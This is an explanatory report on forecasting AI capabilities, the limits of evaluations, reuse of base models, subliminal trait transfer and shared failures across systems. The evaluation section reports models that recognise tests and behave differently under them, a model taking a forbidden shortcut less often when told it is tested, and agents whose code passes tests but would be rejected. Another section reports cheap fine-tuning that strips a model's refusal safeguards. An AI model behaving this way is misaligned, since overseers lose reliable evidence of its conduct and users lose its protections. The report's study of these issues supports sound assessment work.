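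Zhao and colleagues trained small models of English grammar from scratch, again with 80 seeds for each setting. The models had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The training questions fitted two rules equally well. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary. The other moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most of the six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences where the two rules give different questions, but some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%. Models following either rule do almost perfectly on sentences like those in training, so an ordinary test would not distinguish them.

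These results show that both sides of the original dispute were partly right. The sceptics were right that a smooth trend can underlie a sudden jump, but in these experiments the smooth trend was in the probability that a training run succeeds. Those who believed in the jumps were right that individual models differed sharply, even on a continuous metric, but they tended to treat the size at which one model succeeded as the size that the ability requires.

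Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar behaviour in language models trained from scratch. They used Pythia, a public family of models with saved versions from throughout training, and looked at ten seeds for each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. The probability a model assigned to the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between two saved versions. The jump came at a different time for each seed and, on average, earlier in larger models.

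The leap coincided with attention heads learning to copy from the right places, much as induction heads do. When Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version of the model just after the leap and transferred them into the version just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. The finding therefore passes two of the checks that *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends for claims of emergence, a change of metric and evidence of a mechanism. But the tasks were elementary and the models were tiny by current standards.

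The random seed used in training probably matters less in large models, at least for most of what they do. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the predictions became more alike again only in the larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work, cites a study in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differed substantially.

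Both findings are compatible with Zhao's, since nearly every run should succeed at a task that is easy for a large model. The seed would matter most for abilities that a model can only just learn, which are often the ones an assessor of a new model most wants to know about. Because of the seed, a provider who retrains a model by the same recipe may also get a different result, so the new version needs its own tests.

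### When the real effect is all-or-nothing

Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, which is sensible if the aim is to predict a score. But an assessor has to predict effects on people, many of which are all-or-nothing. A payment does not reach the right account if one digit of the account number is wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run. Exact match is the more relevant metric in such cases, and a sudden rise in it means that the model can suddenly be used for more things.

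*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail metric but improves smoothly on a finer one. For an impact assessment, the more useful question is which metric corresponds more closely to the harm being assessed.

A smooth metric can still help if the assessor knows how to calculate the effect from it. Take a task of 50 steps in which any mistake causes failure. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the task 22% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 61% of the time. A forecast of per-step accuracy that is off by two percentage points would normally count as very good, but here it could miss most of the change in the effect. An agent that corrects its own mistakes will do better than this calculation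 suggests, but the assessor can't tell how much better from its per-step accuracy.

Completing test tasks does not by itself make a model useful. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users and policymakers care about whether a model can do mathematics rather than its score on a particular mathematics benchmark, because mathematical ability determines whether it can file someone's taxes or price their insurance.

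Whether people let a model do a task also depends on their judgement. A firm might ignore a tool that gets 80% of cases right but hand over the whole job to one that gets 95% right, in which case a gradual improvement in the model would produce a sudden change in its use. Schaeffer and colleagues raised the possibility that people's judgements have such thresholds, but knew of no studies that had measured them.

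## How far a model's abilities can be forecast

Before training a large language model, developers can forecast its pretraining loss (its average error in predicting text) fairly accurately, but they can't yet forecast which new abilities it will have, or at what size or point in training each will appear. An impact assessment depends mostly on the abilities, because the loss is a poor guide to whether a model can, for example, find the flaws in a bank's software.

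### What a scaling law forecasts

A scaling law is a formula that developers fit to the results of small training runs and then use to predict larger ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in slightly simpler notation is:

loss = E + a/p^α + b/d^β

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training data. Developers estimate the other five numbers from small runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because no model can predict text perfectly. Training takes roughly 6pd arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can use the formula to choose between a larger model and more data. If α and β were both 0.3, and the developer always chose the best balance, each hundredfold increase in computation would halve the part of the loss above E.

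Fitting the formula badly can be expensive. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. According to Lourie and colleagues, the earlier advice led developers to train GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM on too little data.

The formula has no term for translation, arithmetic or any other task, and a new ability may barely affect the average loss. Suppose one token in every 100,000 is the answer to a three-digit sum. If a model learns to add, and the probability it gives to those answers rises from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1, its average loss falls by only about 0.00007.

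Loss can still indicate ability indirectly. Du and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss got similar scores on a range of tests. Lourie and colleagues cite later evidence that this holds across changes in model size, design and how the text is divided into tokens, as long as the training data stays the same. A developer can use this to infer that two models have similar abilities, but not to predict what a model will do at a loss that no model has reached before.

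Developers also keep changing their training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better model designs. Because the training data differed, Patel and Han couldn't compare the models by their loss and used ten fairly easy tests instead. They think data quality may matter less for large models, which have more capacity for low-quality text.

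### Extrapolating from small models

Testing a series of small models and extending the trend in their scores often fails to predict a larger model's abilities. In a study by Lourie and others, cited in a later paper by Lourie and colleagues, as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 10% and one wrong option 12%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model gives the right option three times the probability but still gets the question wrong. Even if the right option's average probability follows a smooth trend, a researcher would need to know how the probability of every option changes on each question to forecast the score.

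Poorly chosen training settings can also hide a trend. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, then tested the laws on a model with 268 million. At each size they tried different combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. With four combinations per size, no law was visible. With 16 the results were still too noisy, and with 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly. They needed 256 combinations for an accurate one.

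Small models are much harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This probably explains some earlier reports that small experiments were useless. But the test model was only about eight times the size of the largest model used for fitting, and Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate further. They trust small experiments more for learning how the effect of a design choice changes as models grow than for making exact forecasts.

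### Giving small models hints

Small models often score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by making the test easier. The model sees the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In another version, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. The hint level, H, is zero for the original test and rises as the model gets more help.

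One of their tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, the models in their main series scored close to zero until they had been through about 10²² training operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. The researchers then fitted this formula to the small models' scores at every hint level:

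accuracy = max(F, S + (T − S) × σ(w₁C + w₂H + w₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of the training computation. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. S and T set the bottom and top of the curve, and F is a floor for the scores. Because the formula adds C and H, extra help has the same effect as extra computation. If w₂ were twice w₁, for instance, raising H by 0.5 would have the same effect as a tenfold increase in computation. To forecast a larger model's score on the original test, the researchers enter its computation for C and set H to zero.

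They tried this on a model trained with 10²³ operations, which actually scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The hinted forecast in this comparison used the version with the stronger model:

| Method | Largest training run used in the fit | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scaling law | 10²⁰ operations | 13 percentage points too low |
| Ordinary scaling law | 10²² operations | 12 percentage points too low |
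| Hinted scaling law | 10²⁰ operations | within 3 percentage points |

The forecast made with hints therefore extended to a scale a thousand times that of the largest run it used. Hints cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 across several model families, with harder mathematics and expert-level exam questions included.

This is the most promising method here for a provider with a particular ability in mind, but it was tested under favourable conditions. The main comparisons left out families in which no model scored above zero on the original test, so they show how well the method forecasts abilities that do appear, but not how often it would predict one that never does. The provider also needs suitable test questions, with either worked solutions or a stronger model to give hints. A stronger model may not exist if the aim is to forecast the most capable model in the world.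 Van Adrichem and colleagues note that adapting a small model to the task or allowing it more attempts could also make a test easier, but they didn't try either.

### Watching for a circuit during training

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tries to predict when a model will learn to copy repeated sequences within a single training run. This ability depends on induction heads, which rely on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Howe used the formation of that earlier head as the warning signal.

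In the main experiment, Howe trained 30 two-layer Transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random seeds. The ability to copy appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the training run. Howe calibrated the forecast on 15 of the models and predicted a 300-step window in which each of the others would learn to copy. All 15 did so within their window. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the models equally well, but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the change was already under way.

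An alarm also shouldn't go off when the ability isn't coming. Howe trained 15 more models that couldn't learn to copy, because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then settled the rule before testing it on new models. It was right for all ten wider models and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language.

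The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which the previous token was useful for another reason. The earlier head then formed in all ten models that couldn't learn to copy, and each one set off a false alarm. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring some early copying behaviour before the alarm could go off. The length of the warning also depended on the training settings, and halving the learning rate more than doubled it. A proportional rule worked better, because the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off.

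Howe limits these claims to small models and to abilities whose early circuits researchers already know. That probably excludes most of the abilities an assessor would worry about. Researchers identified the induction circuit by studying models that already had it, so they can't use the same approach to predict an ability that nobody has seen. A warning during training can help a provider decide whether to continue, but it comes too late to inform the decision to start.

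### How forecasts have fared since 2024

Most forecasts assume that developers will make the next model in much the same way as the last. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated six months ahead and concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held. It added that it couldn't rule out a break in the trend, for example from a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computation.

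Reasoning models had already caused one such break. These models write out their working at length before they answer, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates that the best score on its general capability index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models.

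Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress on four measures had sped up, by fitting curves to earlier results and checking them against later ones. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration: the general index, a combined mathematics score, and the length of tasks that models can complete successfully half the time. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

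All three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it gave models only five attempts at each programming task and no external tools, and it included only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

An industry-wide trend can also hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger argues that progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and in Anthropic's only in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. If so, a forecast of Anthropic's next model based on the industry trend could have been too high or too low, depending on the year.

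Reasoning models also caused problems for a method of getting more information out of tests that had become too easy. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), AI judges compared how models had reached their correct answers, and these comparisons were used to estimate how the models would do on harder questions. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model matched the average of the previous half-year's models. But judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. In mathematics and science, the judges did no better than that simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested.

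In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

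Under a scaling law with fixed coefficients, each tenfold increase in computation gives a smaller improvement than the last. A sudden steepening therefore means that OpenAI was adding computation faster, or had changed its methods or data. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. This seems plausible, though gw doesn't claim to be certain of it. Even if it's right, a forecaster using the earlier trend would have missed the change.

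The figures have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

For most of the period before 2026, pretraining loss was also a poor guide to what OpenAI's models could do. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from later training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent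 research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but considers its omission of reinforcement learning a drawback for setting limits.

The loss also doesn't show which abilities a model will have. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki's own post lists among the measure's problems that it is detached from practical tests and that its floor, the E in the scaling law, is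 unknown.

### What tests of a finished model miss

A provider can avoid some of these problems by testing a model once it exists. But tests before public release can still come too late, since the provider's own staff may already be using the model. In a January 2025 post listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that pre-deployment testing isn't an adequate way to manage risk.

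The results also depend on how the testers use the model. GPT-3, for instance, recovered far more scrambled words when the prompt included examples. With current models, testers must also decide which tools to provide, how many attempts to allow and how much computation to use for each answer. A low score may only mean that the testers didn't give the model enough help. Users who later build better software around the model may get better results from it than the testers did.

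Scores can also be too high. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined code that recent AI agents had written to fix problems in real software projects. The code had passed the automatic tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half. A small amount of further training can also change what the testers measured. In another METR experiment, fine-tuning four reasoning models on a small dataset raised their average compliance with instructions about how to write their reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8% on tasks unlike those in the training set.

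Tests of models' abilities are getting less informative as the models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. For a METR note of 16 November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. More recent models were better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that can do this could behave well only during alignment tests.

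However, recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings and restrictions in safety tests with their responses in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Correctly explaining what the test was for improved its score substantially, while a wrong explanation lowered it.

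*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that fits this pattern. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to do so, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a test of agent behaviour. The same statement hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one task, but it suggests that a provider can't assume a new version will respond to tests as the old one did.

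Providers have started to measure how often models act on the belief that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's investigators found internal signs of this in 43% of the transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how the belief had changed the model's behaviour, so an assessor can't tell from the 43% figure whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

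## How one model comes to underlie many products

Training a foundation model is expensive, but a developer has to do it only once. Adapting the finished model to a new task usually costs far less, so most organisations build on a model that someone else has trained.

### Why reuse is cheaper

Suppose that a base model costs $100 million to train and $200,000 to adapt to each product. These figures are only illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever the first is much larger than the second. If N products share the base model, each costs an average of $100 million / N + $200,000:

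| Products sharing the base model | Share of the training cost | Adaptation | Total per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000,000 | $200,000 | $100,200,000 |
| 10 | $10,000,000 | $200,000 | $10,200,000 |
| 100 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

A company that expects to earn $2 million from a product can't afford to train its own model, but it could pay its share if a hundred products used the same one. If the model were open-weight, with parameters published by its developer for anyone to download, the company might pay only to adapt it. Large providers also have an advantage, because a provider with 100 customers has to charge each of them ten times as much as one with 1,000 to recover the same training cost.

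The cost of safety work is spread across products in the same way. Bommasani and Liang point out that developers can focus efforts such as reducing bias on a few models that many applications use. If a provider spent $5 million on this work and 1,000 products used its model, the cost would be $5,000 per product.

Adapting a base model sometimes takes more computation than training it did. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, released a coding model called Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model came from the base. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much computation as Moonshot's. Reusing Kimi K2.5 still saved Cursor the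 first quarter of the computation and the research needed to make a base model work.

The example also leaves out the cost of running a model, which grows with use. A company with very heavy use may do better with its own model, designed for its one task. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Cursor is now training new models from scratch and may not rely on Moonshot for much longer.

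### What products from different companies can share

Many companies that train their own models still draw on the same public collections of web text, so their models can pick up the same errors and stereotypes.

Different models can also share an architecture. Wu (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the example of Inkling, the first open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Inkling's design largely follows that of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, but Thinking Machines trained its own parameters.

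Products have much more in common when they start from the same parameters. Wu lists four companies outside China that have built products on versions of Kimi: Cursor, Cognition and Cosine for programming, and Harvey for legal work. Harvey spent about two months training Kimi K3 on roughly 1,750 simulated legal work environments. The resulting model fully completed nearly twice as many general legal tasks as the original K3.

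Many deployers don't have a copy of the model's parameters. They send each request to the provider's servers and get an answer, so they can't examine the model, and the provider can change or withdraw it for everyone at once.

A developer can also train one model on another's outputs, a method called distillation. Thinking Machines used several open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, to write the examples for Inkling's first round of fine-tuning. Inkling took much of its design from one Chinese company and some of its early training data from another, but a register of base models would list it as independent of both.

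These links can form long chains. US security agencies have accused six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If they are right, an American product built on a Chinese model may behave in ways that originated in a different American model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* explains why such a chain is hard to trace backwards. Different models can produce the same output, so the output alone doesn't identify its source. Training data and tools can also pass through several firms that document little about where the data and tools came from.

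### American firms and Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The report found that these models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

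The chairs examined three companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the details:

- **Airbnb** runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- **Anysphere** built Composer 2 on Kimi, which became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.
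- **DoorDash** had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid a Chinese developer nor kept a commercial agreement with one. Such use is hard to track because downloading a model creates no invoice or list of customers. Airbnb had said publicly that it used Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", according to the letter quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). But a guest asking about a booking would have no particular reason to know. Composer 2 is the more striking case because many of its users are programmers, who are better placed than most people to ask what a model is built on.

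In its answers, DoorDash also gave a rare estimate of how long it takes to replace a model. It said that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately.

The chairs chose the three companies as illustrations, so the report can't establish how common undisclosed dependence is. Their main concern is Chinese influence, and their 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. But an undisclosed American base model would be just as hard for an assessor to find. The chairs also recommend an AI bill of materials, as Smalley (2026) also reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. This list of the components that went into a product would help in both cases. To cover a case like Inkling, it would have to include the models that generated the training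 data.

### How concentrated the market is

An assessor would ideally know how many products, and how many people, depend on each base model. In 2023, Bommasani and others began *Ecosystem Graphs*, a public map that links datasets to the models trained on them, and models to the applications that use them. That March, it covered 262 datasets, models and applications from 63 organisations, with 356 links between them. If someone finds a flaw in a dataset, the map shows which models and products to check. But it can include only the links that companies disclose, so when Composer 2 was released, the map would have missed its base model.

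Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that over the previous year Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. The House committees cite the same share. In April they also cited an estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads grew from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025.

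Both figures are shares by country, so the 41% could come from one dominant company or twenty competing ones, and a single failure would pose very different risks in each case. Downloads are also a poor measure of dependence, since a student may download a model to try it once, while Airbnb can serve 80,000 interactions a day from a single copy. The workload estimate is closer to what an assessor needs, but the committees describe it only as reported.

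*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes a handful of well-resourced organisations dominating development of the most advanced models, while smaller ones concentrate on niche uses or build on open models. This fits the economics, but the models within one company can still vary considerably, as DoorDash's 25 model families show.

### Whether improvements and defects reach every product

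Bommasani and colleagues expected a base model's improvements to reach everything built on it, an effect they call leverage, and its flaws to do the same. This is true of some products but not others.

An improvement to a model immediately reaches products that use it through the provider's servers, but it doesn't change copies that have already been downloaded. Cursor's Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, was still based on Kimi K2.5, so it didn't improve when Moonshot launched the full Kimi K3 system in July. To benefit, Cursor would have to repeat its own training on the new model. Likewise, a developer who corrects an open-weight model can't correct the copies that other companies have already adapted.

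Adaptation can also remove a base model's good properties. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu refused about 95% of the requests in question with its original safeguards, but further work costing an estimated $4,400 reduced this to between 3% and 6%. A provider's safety test is therefore weak evidence of how safe a product is once its maker has changed the model's parameters.

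In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed and three colleagues tested whether social biases in a base model survive adaptation. They fine-tuned language models to identify people's occupations from their biographies and to detect toxic comments. Reducing bias in the base model did little to make the finished classifiers fairer, which suggests that products don't simply inherit bias. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained the classifiers' unequal treatment of different groups better than bias in the base model did.

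Pretraining still mattered. Steed and colleagues tried to reduce bias with simple changes to how often certain words occurred together in the fine-tuning data, but this didn't work on pretrained models. So an assessor can't rely on a clean base model, or on a simple correction to the adaptation data, to make the product fair. The experiments used small models that sorted text into categories. Many current products adapt a model only by prompting, so the base model's biases probably matter more in them.

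Adaptation is most likely to remove a defect when the new training examples are directly relevant to it, as when OpenAI used harmless examples to reverse emergent misalignment. A defect that appears only in unusual circumstances is more likely to survive. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company adapting such a model to ordinary programming would probably have no examples of those topics in its training data or tests.

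### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a trait to another through data that seemed to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original method:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
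2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

In one version, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before the training and in 50.4% afterwards.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short mathematical explanation. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the base model and θ₀ + εΔ those of the teacher, where Δ is the direction in which the bias moved them and ε is the distance. The student also starts at θ₀, and training on the numbers moves it by a small amount δ. Its squared distance from the teacher then changes by:

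‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

If δ points even partly in the direction Δ, the second term is positive, and for a small enough step it outweighs the first, so the student ends up closer to the teacher. For example, a model might have only two parameters, both starting at 0, and the teacher's bias might have moved it to (1, 0). If training on the numbers moves the student to (0.1, 0.3), its squared distance from the teacher falls from 1 to 0.9² + 0.3² = 0.9, even though the second parameter moved more than the first. Training on the numbers can move the student toward the teacher because the change that made the teacher prefer wolves also slightly changed which numbers it writes. A student built on another base model starts from different parameters, where moving in the same direction may have a different effect.

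This explanation suggests that teacher and student must share a base model, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started training from different random parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the idea more closely with small public models, most of them from the Pythia family. They counted how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every one of the control students, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model:

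| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Chance would rarely have produced more than about 5% in the middle column, so transfer doesn't require a shared base model, although it is much stronger with one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after unusually long training, which damaged the student's general ability to predict text, so a commercial developer would probably see less transfer.

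Even with a shared base model, the effect is fragile. The 50.4% figure for wolves came from asking the question under the same standard opening instruction used in fine-tuning. With no opening instruction, the figure was 12.9%. Nief and colleagues had also used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the originals unchanged. With far fewer added parameters, the student named the wolf in only 1% of its answers, and when they trained all the model's parameters, the effect disappeared. Tang and colleagues did find transfer in a Pythia model after training all its parameters, so the disappearance isn't universal. For an assessor, the dependence on the opening instruction may matter more, since a test with the wrong one could miss the trait.

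Developers often train a small "student" model on a large "teacher" model's probabilities for every possible next token instead of its finished text. A shared base model then matters less to whether the student picks up the teacher's traits. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between models with different bases in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the teacher had more effect than one built on the student's own base model. The text never mentioned bears, but the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for words like "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer, which filtering the text alone would not have done.

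Ordinary prose can also carry a bias between unrelated models. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes work by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset of concise answers passed biases from one model family to another. None of the defences they tried could reliably detect the biases in the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that such transfer can happen when the questions cover a broad range of subjects, though subliminal learning is still most consistent between copies of the same model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model may also acquire a different trait related to the teacher's. Testing only for the original trait could therefore miss the change.

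A preference for wolves is harmless, but these experiments show that reading the training data is not enough to establish what a model will learn from it. An assessor also needs to know which model wrote the data and whether that model shares a base with the one in training. Kimi K2.5 helped to write training examples for Inkling. The two models have different parameters, so a bias is unlikely to transfer strongly through something like number sequences, but the ordinary wording of the examples could still have carried one.

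## Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

Researchers measure whether models make the same mistakes by running several systems on the same cases. They can't tell just from knowing which base model each product uses, because adaptation can remove some of a base model's flaws, and products with different base models can go wrong in the same way. The mistakes usually overlap much more than they would by chance, but researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from similarities between the models and how much from some cases being hard for any model.

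### Comparing joint failures with chance

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed a measure of outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person*. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share we would expect if the systems failed people independently:

ratio = observed share failed by every system / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Each f is the failure rate of one system. Suppose the same people apply to three employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the decisions were independent, all three employers would reject 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the applicants. If all three in fact reject the same 30%, the ratio is 30 / 12.5 = 2.4. A ratio of 1 means joint failures are as common as they would be if the systems failed independently.

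With this measure, the paper found that shared training data reliably made outcomes more alike and that a shared foundation model had mixed effects. The effect of shared data was usually stronger for individuals than for demographic groups.

Those were research models. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied systems that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies were selling between 2020 and 2022. They had results for three competing systems on each of 11 datasets. All three systems failed together more often than independence predicts on every dataset, and the published error rates give these ratios for four of them:

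| Task | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| Emotions in photographs of faces | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| Sentiment of shopping reviews | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 43 |
| Spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

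The systems can't all fail together more often than the most accurate one fails, so the ratio has a maximum, which is much higher when errors are rare. The maximum is 4 for three employers who each reject half of their applicants, and 2,500 for three systems that are each wrong 2% of the time. The 65-fold difference in the ratio therefore doesn't mean that the spoken-command systems are 65 times more alike than the systems that judge faces.

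Tasks are easier to compare by the share of the best system's errors that the other two also make. This share is 53% for spoken commands and 54% for faces, so when the best system fails someone, the chance that at least one competitor works for them is slightly below half.

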